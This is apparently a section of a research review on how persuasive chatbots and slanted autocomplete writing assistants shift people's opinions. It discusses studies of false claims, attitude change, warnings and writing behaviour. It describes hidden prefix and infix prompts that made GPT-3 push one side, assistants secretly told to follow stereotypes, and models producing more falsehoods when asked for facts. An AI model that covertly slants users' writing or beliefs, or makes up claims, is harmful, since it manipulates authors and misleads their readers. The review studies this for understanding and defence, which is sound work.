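Asking a model for more facts can produce more false claims. In the 2025 British experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. The researchers had validated it against two professional fact-checkers. It rated 62 percent of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o as accurate when the instructions called for facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that 30 percent of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations, compared with 16 percent on average.

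The falsehoods don't appear to make the arguments more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the British experiments and Lin's, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth." The British team tested this by telling one model to make things up, which didn't increase its effect. But the test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from the team's statistical analysis, which found no added effect from inaccurate claims after accounting for the total number of claims.

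Readers were also poor at noticing errors. In the 2026 experiments, participants were barely more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). An author writing with an assistant may be no better at spotting false claims, and she passes on any she accepts to her own readers.

### Whether the effects would survive outside a survey

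Most of the change had disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who repeated their ratings, five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a model raised the average donation by 21 pence, three times the increase from talking to a professional fundraiser, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

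The attitude change that remained suggests that participants were not merely telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since they would have had little reason to give a similar answer most of a year later. The donations also make politeness alone a less likely explanation, because they cost participants real money. But the remaining effect of 1.9 points is uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.3, and comes from a single conversation. Nobody knows whether repeated contact would maintain it. Schoenegger and colleagues found that models became less persuasive over successive exchanges, while human persuaders did not.

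The participants were also unusually attentive. Nearly all these experiments recruited people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and the British team turned away anyone who failed a short writing test. The researchers point out that participants in 2025 could have collected their fixed fee after two turns but mostly kept going. This shows that they found the conversation tolerable once they had set time aside for it, but not that they would seek one out. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body behind the British experiments, leaves open whether people would do so.

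Getting people to talk to the chatbot may be the bigger problem for campaigns. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two experiments in which persuading a voter cost an estimated $48 to $75 by chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Traditional methods were still better at reaching large numbers of people.

This objection is weaker for writing assistants. The resident opens her email program or a chatbot to finish a text, and she can see slanted suggestions there even if she has no interest in political debate. She may see dozens in a week, but each is likely to be a few words long, and she may be concentrating on her own next sentence.

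### Why readers are a poor stand-in for authors

People in these experiments usually knew that someone was trying to change their minds. Lin and colleagues' participants were aware that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, and a 200-word case for a smoking ban is plainly meant to persuade. Knowing this can put readers on guard. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at correcting misconceptions about economics among people who had reason to think it partisan. Learning only that a machine wrote the text may not have this effect, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite a finding that messages were equally persuasive when labelled as AI-generated. In co-writing, by contrast, an author may take an inline suggestion as help with wording and never ask whether it favours a side.

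Readers also had no text of their own to finish. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the median participant typed 68 words, mostly in answer to a chatbot that was arguing for a position. If the resident were answering such a chatbot, she would probably rehearse her own case for more frequent buses. Biased scanning would then weaken the chatbot's effect on her opinion, whereas it would strengthen an assistant's effect when she completes its suggestion.

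Participants in these studies gave a private rating and published nothing under their names, so they had no public statement to justify afterwards, and the researchers had no stated views or choices of topic to measure. The participants' situation was closer to that of people who read AI-assisted posts than to that of people who write them.

Experiments in which people read AI-written arguments provide a baseline for judging the effects of co-writing. A suggestion about "rising costs" contains almost no checkable information, so if information were the only route of influence, a few such suggestions should shift an author's opinion less than the two to seven points that a full 200-word message shifts a reader's. A larger shift would suggest that something in the act of writing also influences opinion. The cleanest way to test this is to give the same arguments to readers and writers in one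 experiment, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did when they compared autocomplete with a static list.

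## Experiments with autocomplete that favours one side

Unlike someone who sets out to debate a chatbot, an author using autocomplete encounters the program's arguments while writing her own sentences. Jakesch and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which slanted suggestions affected people's film and restaurant reviews. In 2023 they tested whether such suggestions could also change what people believe about a public issue.

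### The social media experiment

The researchers built a mock Reddit discussion page and had 1,506 Americans reply to a post about whether social media is good for society. They wanted a topic on which people had mixed views and would listen to the other side. Participants had to write at least five sentences and earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work. The researchers randomly assigned them to write alone (507 people), with an assistant that favoured social media (508) or with one that opposed it (491).

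Whenever a participant stopped typing for 750 milliseconds, the editor requested a continuation from GPT-3. The suggestion began to appear in grey about a second and a half after the pause, letter by letter and at an uneven speed, as if someone were typing it. Each suggestion was at least two sentences long. Participants could accept it one word at a time with the tab key, ask for a different one or keep typing.

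To slant the suggestions, the software placed a hidden instruction before the participant's text in each request, telling GPT-3 to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. This *prefix prompt* wasn't enough, because GPT-3 tended to continue in the participant's direction when she had argued firmly for one side. The researchers therefore added an *infix prompt*, a second hidden instruction just before her latest sentence. For example, if she had written "Social media ruins teenagers' sleep. It also", the software would insert an instruction between those two sentences to write one sentence on why social media is good. GPT-3 might then suggest "helps them stay close to friends".

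The method mostly worked. Raters judged that 86 percent of the complete sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side, as did 62 percent of the suggestions that finished a sentence the participant had begun. Without the infix prompt, however, the assistant would often have helped participants make their own case. The researchers wanted to test what a company could do if it set out to push a view, and ordinary autocomplete may have much less effect.

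### Changes in the posts

Another 500 people labelled the 9,223 sentences in the posts as favourable to social media, critical of it, both or neither. In the control group, 28 percent of sentences were favourable and 38 percent critical. Participants whose assistant favoured social media were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to write a favourable sentence, and those whose assistant opposed it were 2.0 times as likely to write a critical one.

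These ratios come from logistic regression, which normally compares odds instead of percentages. If they are odds ratios, favourable sentences rose from 28 percent to about 44 percent and critical ones from 38 percent to about 55 percent, which are large increases but less than a doubling. On a scale from −1 (entirely critical) to +1 (entirely favourable), each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29 (d = 0.5).

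Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, wrote another 25 percent together with the assistant and took 11.5 percent entirely from it. About one in four participants accepted no suggestions, while one in ten let the assistant write more than three quarters of the post.

Paid online workers have a reason to hurry, so Jakesch and colleagues checked whether convenience explained the result. The assistant shifted posts by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 (d = 0.34) among those who took four to six minutes, so the effect wasn't confined to people who rushed. But this comparison doesn't show that taking more time protects authors from influence, because the researchers didn't assign writing times. Accepting a suggestion is quicker than typing, so some participants finished early because they had accepted so many.

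### Changes in attitude

Participants then took a survey that included the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" In the control group, 35 percent said it was good and 33 percent said it wasn't. Among people who wrote with the favourable assistant, 45 percent said it was good, a difference of d = 0.22. The critical assistant moved answers the other way by d = 0.19. Both effects are small by convention and less than half the size of the change in the posts.

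Using two opposed assistants was a good choice because any assistant might change people's answers a little, for example by making the task more pleasant and leaving them better disposed toward technology. Both groups used the same editor but ended up about 0.4 standard deviations apart, a gap that only the content of the suggestions can explain.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated an opinion may feel committed to it. This doesn't undermine the main result, since participants were assigned at random, but it weakens any claim about people who agreed or disagreed with their assistant. To sort participants into these groups, the researchers asked them at the end what they had believed before taking part, and the assistants had affected those recollections too, by 14 percent of a standard deviation. Some people who initially opposed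 their assistant's view were therefore probably counted as having shared it. The finding that opponents accepted fewer suggestions is plausible, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

Demand effects are a less serious worry because the key question didn't come straight after the writing, and only about 14 percent of participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

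Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information was the whole explanation, because posts leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence instead of shifting gradually as the arguments accumulated. This is weak evidence, since the first suggestion can contain a reason the writer hadn't considered, and she can use it at once. The order of sentences in a post also doesn't show when the writer changed her mind.

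### Whether participants noticed

Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10 percent disagreed that the assistant's suggestions were "balanced and reasonable" when the suggestions supported their view, compared with 30 percent when the suggestions opposed it. Even in the latter group, more than half called the assistant balanced. Most participants also thought it had expertise, and only 15 percent of those whose view the suggestions opposed said it lacked knowledge.

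They were also reluctant to say that it had influenced them. About 34 percent of those who shared the assistant's view said it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20 percent of the others. The paper treats this as a lack of awareness. That seems fair for the posts, but many of the people who denied any influence may have been right about their attitudes. The favourable assistant raised the share of people who called social media good by ten percentage points, which could happen even if most participants didn't change their minds.

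Jakesch and colleagues call this latent persuasion. It can happen without anyone intending to persuade, because a model may favour a view by accident, and that view may vary by user or topic. A default on an organ donation form is visible, but even the developers of a writing tool may not know which opinions it makes easy to express.

The experiment supports only part of this idea. Jakesch and colleagues slanted the assistant deliberately and used two hidden prompts to maintain the slant. Accidental slants are usually weaker and less consistent. The researchers reply that their design could also underestimate the effect, because participants used the assistant only once. People use real assistants repeatedly, and millions may share the same model. Both points are reasonable, and the experiment doesn't show which matters more.

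### Standardised tests and four political issues

Much of the same team then ran two more experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). They preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting data, so they couldn't try different analyses until one showed an effect.

In the first of these experiments, 1,485 participants each wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardised tests. According to Dolan, one group wrote alone, while a second received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, always in favour of testing. A third group had no assistant but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. In the survey afterwards, the question about testing appeared among unrelated ones.

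On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that the essays also shifted toward the assistant's position and concludes that the information in the suggestions doesn't fully explain the influence.

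That conclusion is reasonable, but both groups wrote an essay, so the comparison isn't between reading and writing. The groups differed in how they received the arguments. A writer can skim a list and forget it by her second paragraph. A suggestion appears when she is looking for words, is based on what she has just typed, and may repeat a point she has already seen. Any of these could make it more effective. To isolate the effect of writing, the researchers would have needed another group that read the suggestions, with the same timing and wording, while watching someone else write.

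In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In one example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

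The researchers had measured everyone's opinion weeks earlier. Since then, the opinions of people who wrote with the assistant had moved toward the side it favoured, while the control group's had not changed.

| | Jakesch and colleagues | Williams-Ceci and colleagues, testing | Williams-Ceci and colleagues, four issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,506 | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Model | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
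| Side the assistant favoured | For or against, at random | For standardised tests | One side per issue |
| Opinion measured beforehand | No, only recalled afterwards | No | Yes, weeks earlier |
| Compared with | No assistant | No assistant, or a list of arguments | No assistant, or an assistant with a warning or debriefing |
| Change in attitude | d = 0.22 and d = 0.19 | Nearly half a point out of five | Toward the assistant's side |

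Measuring participants' opinions several weeks before they write fixes the main gap in the 2023 study. Researchers can track how each person's opinion changes without relying on her memory, and she is unlikely to write her essay to match an earlier answer she barely remembers. The topics also improve on the earlier study. The death penalty is a harder test than a question about social media because many Americans have settled views on it, and an effect found across several issues is less likely to depend on something peculiar to one of them.

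The design of the testing experiment is weaker in one respect. Its assistant argued only in favour of testing, so the comparison with people who wrote alone can't separate the effect of the slant from the effect of having an assistant at all. The 2023 result makes it unlikely that simply having an assistant explains much of the shift.

### How large half a point is

On the survey's scale, as Science News describes it, 1 meant no, 3 meant not sure and 5 meant yes. The scale spans four points, so half a point equals 12.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The actual shift was slightly less than half a point, but it still looks larger than the two to seven points that people moved after reading a 200-word message, and larger than the average of 9.4 points after a nine-minute conversation with a chatbot.

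The measurements still differ even though the units now match. With five options, anyone who changes her answer moves at least 25 points, so an average shift of 12.5 points could mean that half the participants moved one step and the other half didn't move. On a 100-point scale, someone can register a doubt by moving three points.

The timing of the questions also differed. Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same three questions just before and immediately after the conversation. People who remember what they said ten minutes ago may stay close to it to seem consistent, which would make the chatbots look less persuasive. Participants in the testing experiment had no earlier answer to stick to. They may also have had weaker opinions about standardised tests than the British participants had about some of the political issues they discussed.

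Dividing each shift by its standard deviation would put the results in the same units, but the experiments would still be hard to compare because they differed in topic, model and suggestions. A half-point shift in answers about testing would be d = 0.4 if the standard deviation were 1.25 points, or d = 0.5 if it were 1 point. Both are well above the figure of about 0.2 in the social media experiment.

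These assistants also offered more than a few words at a time. An author who paused eight times in the testing experiment would have seen about 190 words of argument, as much as the readers of a typical persuasive message. The death penalty suggestion contained a complete legal argument in 20 words. So the conversion can't show that a short prompt such as "help families who struggle with rising costs" would have a similar effect. The comparison with the list is better evidence that autocomplete has an effect beyond that of the arguments themselves, because the topic, the survey and the participants' instructions were largely the same.

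### People who accepted no suggestions

In the testing experiment, about 30 percent of those who wrote with the assistant accepted none of its text. Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. Williams-Ceci told him, "Mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough."

These people chose to accept nothing, so they may have differed from the control group from the start. The most likely difference is that more of them opposed standardised testing, since opponents may have been more inclined to reject suggestions in favour of it. That would make the finding stronger, because they still ended up more favourable to testing than the control group. But other differences are possible. For example, confident writers may ignore autocomplete, and they may also have done well on standardised tests and think highly of them.

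If the result holds, a default can't be the only route, since these authors rejected the default every time. The result is also harder to explain by cognitive dissonance or self-perception, because both start from something the author has said or done. It doesn't rule them out, because an author can reject a suggestion about fair college admissions and then write her own sentence on the subject, which she has more reason to regard as her own view than a suggestion she accepted. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of logs from a similar assistant, found that suggested topics turned up in essays even after accounting for text that the authors had accepted.

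Biased scanning and new information don't have this difficulty. However, the abstract of the 2026 paper attributes part of the influence to people working the assistant's views into their own writing, because the list had less effect. A more direct test would look at people who accepted no suggestions and whose essays didn't favour the assistant's side. If their attitudes still shifted, the change can't have depended on what they wrote.

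### The warnings that failed

In the four-issue experiment, the researchers told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others right after. Neither message detectably reduced the shift in opinions. Mor Naaman, a Cornell professor who worked on both papers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*).

Warnings have reduced how much chatbots change people's opinions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a model instructed to change their minds. Before the conversation, some read a short notice that such models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present only one side. The notice cut the change in opinion by 48 percent, with a plausible range from 37 to 60 percent. Some participants in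 one of the two experiments also learned which side the model would take, but this made no clear difference.

Part of the contrast may come from the task. Someone arguing with a chatbot has little to do but examine its claims, and a warning gives her a reason to do so. An author who has been warned still has an essay to finish. Even if she distrusts the assistant and rejects its suggestion, she has already read it, and it may have reminded her of an argument.

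The wording of the warning may also matter. Science News compares the autocomplete warning to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, whereas Naaman described telling people that the AI would be biased. Someone watching for factual errors could easily miss bias in suggestions that were all true.

A third possibility is that the autocomplete warnings did help, but not enough for an experiment of this size to detect. If the researchers split the 1,097 participants evenly between no assistant, an assistant alone, an assistant with a warning and an assistant with a debriefing, each group had about 274 people. A simple comparison between two groups that size can reliably detect only differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more, so a warning that halved an effect of d = 0.3 could go unnoticed. Measuring each person's opinion beforehand would make the comparison more sensitive,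 but perhaps not sensitive enough. Orchinik and Rand needed 1,992 people in their larger experiment to establish a reduction of 1.8 points out of 100.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the warnings didn't make "any dent" in the shift, and also that they "didn't reliably reduce" it. The second statement is more cautious and easier to defend. It is fair to conclude that warnings don't reliably protect authors, but not that they have no effect.

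Orchinik and Rand's result may partly be a demand effect, since people who have just read a warning may report less change than they feel. Authors warned about autocomplete should have felt the same pressure, so the lack of any visible reduction among them is more surprising.

### Replications and newer models

No independent laboratory appears to have replicated the finding that inline suggestions shift writers' attitudes. Jakesch, Bhat, Naaman and Lior Zalmanson worked on both the 2023 and the 2026 papers. Preregistration and the range of topics make a chance result unlikely, but another team's editor, participants or survey wording might change the size of the effect.

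Other groups have tested whether slanted suggestions change what people write, with mixed results. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) had 414 people write short stories, some with single-word suggestions like those on a phone keyboard. The suggestions either followed gender stereotypes, for example by making a president a man, or went against them. Suggestions that went against stereotypes led to more anti-stereotypical stories in some scenarios, but stereotypical stories remained more common in every scenario. Participants overrode anti-stereotypical suggestions much more often than stereotypical ones. Single words may be too weak to overcome a strong expectation, or gender stereotypes may be harder to shift than opinions about testing.

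Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, found a stronger effect with a chat assistant based on Meta's Llama 3.3. They had 123 university students write a career plan for a fictional graduate, who had the same biography in every version but was a man in some and a woman in others. They then measured the share of sentences that described the graduate as independent or ambitious. When students wrote without AI, this share was 12 percentage points higher for men than for women. The gap was 24 points with an assistant secretly instructed to follow gender stereotypes and 3 points with a neutral assistant. These gaps are imprecise because there were only about 20 essays for each combination of assistant and gender. Students with an assistant also had to send it at least three requests, so they could not ignore it.

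Hossain and colleagues also discuss an apparent null result from a 2023 experiment, in which Wambsganss and colleagues gave students German-language suggestions for writing peer reviews. The students' reviews showed no gender bias, but neither did the suggestions, so there was no bias to pass on. None of these three experiments measured whether the writers' own beliefs had changed.

Another limitation is that the attitude results come from three older models, the newest of which, GPT-4, dates from 2023. A current model might fit its suggestions more closely to the author's sentence and make the slant harder to spot. But it may not be much more persuasive in 24 words, since larger models added little to the effect of a full 200-word message. Orchinik and Rand used a recent model, Grok 4.5, but only in conversation.

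Researchers also don't know how long the shifts last. The 2023 paper describes them as "likely transient", and the 2026 experiments measured only short-term effects. The shifts may fade, as those from chatbot conversations did, but using the same assistant every day might renew them before they do. The text editor from the 2023 study is open source, so another laboratory could repeat the experiment with a 2026 model, a milder slant and a second survey a month later.

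## Interviews and keystroke logs of people writing with suggestions

The autocomplete experiments compared finished posts and survey answers, so they provide little evidence about how people wrote the posts. An author whose post leans toward the view in the assistant's suggestions may have copied the text, put its ideas into her own words, or run out of time to think of others. Researchers have to observe people as they write to find out which of these happened.

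Early studies of this kind mostly examined how people fit suggestions into their work. In 2021, Daniel Buschek and colleagues described nine patterns of behaviour among people writing emails, from ignoring suggestions to accepting several in a row. In 2023, Advait Bhat and colleagues examined how writers weigh suggested phrases while forming their own ideas and sentences. Bhat and colleagues turned to opinion texts in 2026.

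### Replaying a writing session

Researchers gave 19 people in the United States and Britain the same task as in the 2023 social media experiment, again with an assistant randomly assigned to favor one side. Immediately afterwards, each participant joined a video call in which an interviewer played back the whole session, including every suggestion. The interviewer paused at points such as when the participant had accepted or rejected a suggestion, and asked what they had been thinking and planning to write.

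The replay helped participants remember what had happened, but they could still have been wrong about where their ideas came from. Some of the questions may also have steered their answers. For example, the interview guide listed the suggestion as one of two possible sources to mention when asking participants where they got the idea for a sentence.

Bhat and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in the keystroke logs of the 2023 experiment. They removed incomplete sessions and those of unusual length, which left 1,291 of the original 1,506. They used language models to help sort the suggestions and the participants' own text into 20 topics, such as privacy, addiction and distraction, and mental health.

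Researchers who studied interviews and keystroke logs concluded that automatic suggestions lead to reactive writing, in which writers respond to ideas on the screen instead of starting from their own. They divide reactive writing into three stages: attention capture, agreement-governed inclusion and post-hoc personalization.

### Attention capture

*Attention capture* happens when a suggestion appears while the author is still thinking. One participant, a trained writer, had stopped to compose the next thought when a suggested sentence appeared: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The participant started typing faster to keep suggestions from appearing. Others found it easier to judge a sentence than to think of one.

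Linda Flower and John Hayes published the standard account of writing in 1981. It describes authors moving back and forth between searching their memories for ideas, putting those ideas into words and reviewing the result. When software suggests text automatically, an author may review a sentence before she has had an idea.

Evaluating suggestions takes time. On average, people with an assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner than the control group, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. A suggestion was on their screens for about 110 of those seconds. Bhat and colleagues estimated that the control group's pauses would have left suggestions visible for only 72 seconds, and they attribute the extra 37 to 42 seconds to evaluating the suggested text.

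Writers may have spent some of that time waiting, because the 2023 editor revealed and inserted its suggestions bit by bit. A tool that shows and inserts a whole phrase instantly might save more time but interrupt the writer just as much.

The timing result also has a reporting error. A test on 1,291 sessions in three groups should have 1,288 degrees of freedom, but the paper reports 1,512, which would require 1,515 sessions, more than the original dataset contained. The researchers may have run the test on a different version of the data. Their exclusions could also have affected the comparison, since they removed about 17 percent of the sessions with an assistant but only 9 percent of those without one. The true saving may therefore differ from 7.5 percent. But even the top of the reported range, 38 seconds, would be a saving of only 14 percent, so people probably saved much less time than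 the amount of accepted text would suggest.

### Agreement-governed inclusion

Most participants decided whether to keep a suggestion by asking themselves if they agreed with it, which Bhat and colleagues call *agreement-governed inclusion*. This is a much looser test than asking whether they would have made the point themselves. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted text about fake news, harassment and mental health because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Another already thought social media was harmful but would probably have given a different reason without the suggestion.

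Some participants also took polished sentences as a sign of expertise, and two began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end after the first few had seemed sound. Participants generally felt in control because they could reject or delete anything, but they had no control over which ideas the assistant offered.

Suppose someone finds twelve arguments about free buses equally convincing, six for and six against, and her post has room for four. If she picked four at random, she would use two from each side on average. The chance that all four would favour free buses is about 3 percent (15 of the 495 possible combinations).

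Now suppose she has an assistant that offers only arguments in favour. She thinks of the first argument herself, then accepts the next three suggestions she agrees with. Half the time, her post will contain four arguments for free buses and none against. Otherwise, it will contain three for and one against. She believes every sentence in it, but the post makes her sound like a supporter when she is undecided.

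If a writer rejected every weak suggestion from an assistant that argued only for free buses, she would end up with better arguments for them but no more arguments against them. She would have to notice that the opposing side was missing and think of those arguments herself. Many people wouldn't notice, judging by how many of Jakesch and colleagues' participants called a one-sided assistant balanced.

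Bhat and colleagues compare this process to *agenda-setting*, the influence that news organisations have on which issues the public considers important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published a classic study of it in 1972. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press may not succeed in telling people what to think, but it succeeds in telling them "what to think about". A writing assistant could have a similar influence by repeatedly suggesting the same few topics. In the logs, addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6 percent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 percent of the text in the essays people wrote with it.

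The analogy is imperfect because research on agenda-setting usually measures which issues people consider important, whereas Bhat and colleagues counted which issues participants wrote about. Someone may write two sentences about addiction because a suggestion made it easy and still care more about privacy. But readers would see only the two sentences, so suggestions could affect public discussion even if the writer's priorities stayed the same.

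### Post-hoc personalization

In the third stage, *post-hoc personalization*, authors adapt a suggestion to their own voice and experience. One participant accepted a sentence about social media connecting people all over the world, found it too generic, and then explained from personal experience why it was true. The same participant deleted "overall" from a suggested claim that social media was good for society overall, because they were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms. Participants often changed the wording or strength of a suggested claim in this way but kept its main idea.

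This stage gives writers the clearest opportunity to persuade themselves. It may also explain how a suggestion influences text that nobody would recognise as generated. Participants who had seen at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of mentioning it in their essays, and 1.65 times the odds of mentioning it in text they had typed themselves.

If 20 percent of people would otherwise have mentioned privacy, for example, multiplying the odds by 3.97 would raise that share to about 50 percent, and multiplying them by 1.65 would raise it to about 29 percent. In a separate analysis, each suggestion on a topic was associated with about 4.43 more words on that topic in the finished essay, or 1.95 more when Bhat and colleagues counted only text people wrote themselves.

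Not all of those words supported the assistant's view. Two participants responded to suggestions they disliked by arguing the opposite on the same topic. The word count doesn't distinguish rebuttals from endorsements, although the two should affect the author's opinion in opposite ways.

Personalizing a suggestion may also make it harder to remember where the idea came from. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and write a sentence about each. Participants used a chatbot for the idea, the sentence, both or neither. A week later, they had to say where each idea and sentence had come from.

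Participants had the most trouble identifying an idea's source when they and the chatbot had both contributed. When the chatbot supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence, the odds of identifying the source correctly were 95 percent lower than when the participant had done both. For example, if people were right 95 percent of the time about ideas they had thought of and written up alone, that would fall to about 49 percent for the chatbot's ideas that they had written up. Participants were also too confident in their memories.

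An author who builds on a suggested reason could therefore come to think of it as her own and see no need to discount it as the assistant's. When a participant had the idea and the chatbot helped write the sentence, the odds of correctly identifying the idea's source were 86 percent lower, so an author might also attribute her own reason to the assistant. The experiment didn't measure whether either mistake changes opinions.

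### Do topics pass from the assistant to the author?

Topics can also pass from the author to the model, so the figure of 3.97 doesn't establish that suggestions quadruple the odds of writing about a topic. Each request to GPT-3 included the text the participant had already typed. A participant who had written "My nephew can't put his phone down" would probably receive a suggestion about addiction. Her essay would then count as one in which a suggested topic appeared, although she raised it first.

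Leaving out accepted text doesn't solve this problem, because she typed the sentence about her nephew herself. Bhat and colleagues added up suggestions and text over the whole session, so their figures don't show which came first. The hidden instructions didn't prevent the problem either, because they specified which side GPT-3 should take but not which topic it should choose.

Two other things could raise the figures even if the assistant had no influence. First, some topics are likely to come up whether a person or a language model is writing. Both assistants suggested text about friends and family, for example, and many people would have mentioned them anyway. Second, participants who wrote for longer had more opportunities to see suggestions and also wrote more words on most topics.

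Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids most of these difficulties. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Participants' own interests can't plausibly explain this difference, so the assistants almost certainly changed what people wrote about.

The best comparison is between the two assistants. Bhat and colleagues excluded 85 sessions from each assistant group but only 45 from the control group, so the control group may no longer be fully comparable. They also divided the control group's essays into sentences for labelling, but divided the assisted essays at pauses in typing.

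The group comparison doesn't show how much a single suggestion contributes, so the 1.95 extra words are only a correlation. It also covers the whole essay, so it doesn't separate accepted text from text participants wrote themselves. Participants could have typed exactly what they would have typed without suggestions, and the accepted sentences alone would still have shifted the essays' topics.

It is also unclear from this work whether writers changed topic before any change of mind. Someone who is quickly persuaded that social media is harmful will probably write about its harms, even without a suggestion on each one. Each assistant's suggestions always favored one side, so the topics and the position varied together. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal".

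A better experiment would choose the topic of each suggestion at random, regardless of what the author had typed, and count only what the author wrote afterwards. Some suggestions could mention a topic without taking a side. If those also changed authors' attitudes, the choice of topic alone would have an influence.

### Authors who resist suggestions or write first

Three of the 19 interview participants did not write reactively and found the assistant a constant intrusion. They included the trained writer and someone who had noticed the assistant's slant. *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), a study of academic writing, describes similar resistance among students using AI, who generally kept interpretation and voice for themselves. One student, who had worked as a writer, would have been "ashamed" to let AI do the writing, and another checked the AI's information with a search engine.

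Such habits should protect an author from false claims and from sounding like someone else, but AI may still influence her choice of topics. One of the students let AI structure sections of papers, and another used it for a "skeleton" while keeping control of the tone and organisation. A skeleton already suggests which points belong in the text. The students' own accounts may also understate AI's influence, since Bhat and colleagues' participants felt in control even when the assistant had changed their plans.

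Automatic suggestions seem easier to ignore when they don't appear at the cursor. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), 16 employees of a large software company used an experimental editor for a week. The editor showed a small tag beside the text for each suggestion, and participants had to click the tag to read it. They often ignored the tags to avoid losing their train of thought. When they did open a suggestion, they used it for new ideas or to check their own writing.

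*AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach for fiction writers. When a writer briefly stopped typing, the program prepared suggestions and displayed a discreet notification. In one experiment, 11 people wrote short stories with this system and with an assistant they had to prompt. The automatic suggestions appeared to help them express themselves and explore ideas, although there were tensions over timing and control.

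Both studies suggest that attention capture depends on showing the author readable text, not only on the program acting unprompted. But the studies were small, and neither tested an assistant that argued for one side of a public issue. Zhang and colleagues' participants could also choose what kind of help they wanted, for example by setting up an assistant to find evidence, so they had more reason to welcome the help.

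People who have to ask a chatbot for help often start writing on their own first. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis et al., 2026), 16 students had access to a chatbot while they wrote about whether college students should study what interests them. Twelve started the essay themselves and turned to the chatbot later. Their requests were still mostly for arguments and ideas, so the chatbot could influence the content of their essays. The students with a chatbot took longer on average than eight students without one, though groups this small can easily differ by chance.

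Because these students chose when to use the chatbot, the study can't show whether writing first makes a difference. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested this with 393 people. Participants read documents about chemical contamination and wrote an essay on whether a city should accept a $19 million offer. They had either 10 or 30 minutes and were randomly assigned access to a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

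Few participants pasted in the chatbot's text, but many of their arguments matched ones it had given them. For each essay, the researchers counted the arguments that the chatbot had not mentioned. Among people who began without the chatbot, those with 30 minutes made about two more such arguments than those with 10. Among people who had the chatbot from the start, the extra 20 minutes added only 0.28 arguments for those with early access and 0.07 for those with continuous access.

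Part of this difference comes from how they counted arguments. All the valid arguments came from the same documents, so any that the chatbot mentioned could no longer count as the participant's own. This matters most for people with continuous access, who saw 6.7 valid arguments on average. It can't easily explain the result for early access. With 30 minutes, those participants saw only slightly more arguments than people with late access (4.2 against 3.7), yet the extra time gave them far fewer arguments of their own. Seeing the chatbot's answers first probably narrowed their thinking.

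Participants with only 10 minutes wrote better essays if they had the chatbot from the beginning than if they got it at the end. Among those with 30 minutes, participants who got the chatbot late used about as many arguments as those without one (5.3 and 5.1), but their essays were less one-sided, scoring 3.4 on the researchers' measure of bias compared with 4.4.

The changes in the essays resemble the free-bus example in reverse. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added an average of about two arguments for it, all of which had also appeared in the chatbot's answers. One of them had asked whether the city should accept or reject the money. The chatbot listed advantages and disadvantages, and the participant added a point about financial relief. A chatbot that listed only disadvantages would have given this participant no arguments for the offer.

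## Experiments in which AI writes or rewrites the author's whole opinion

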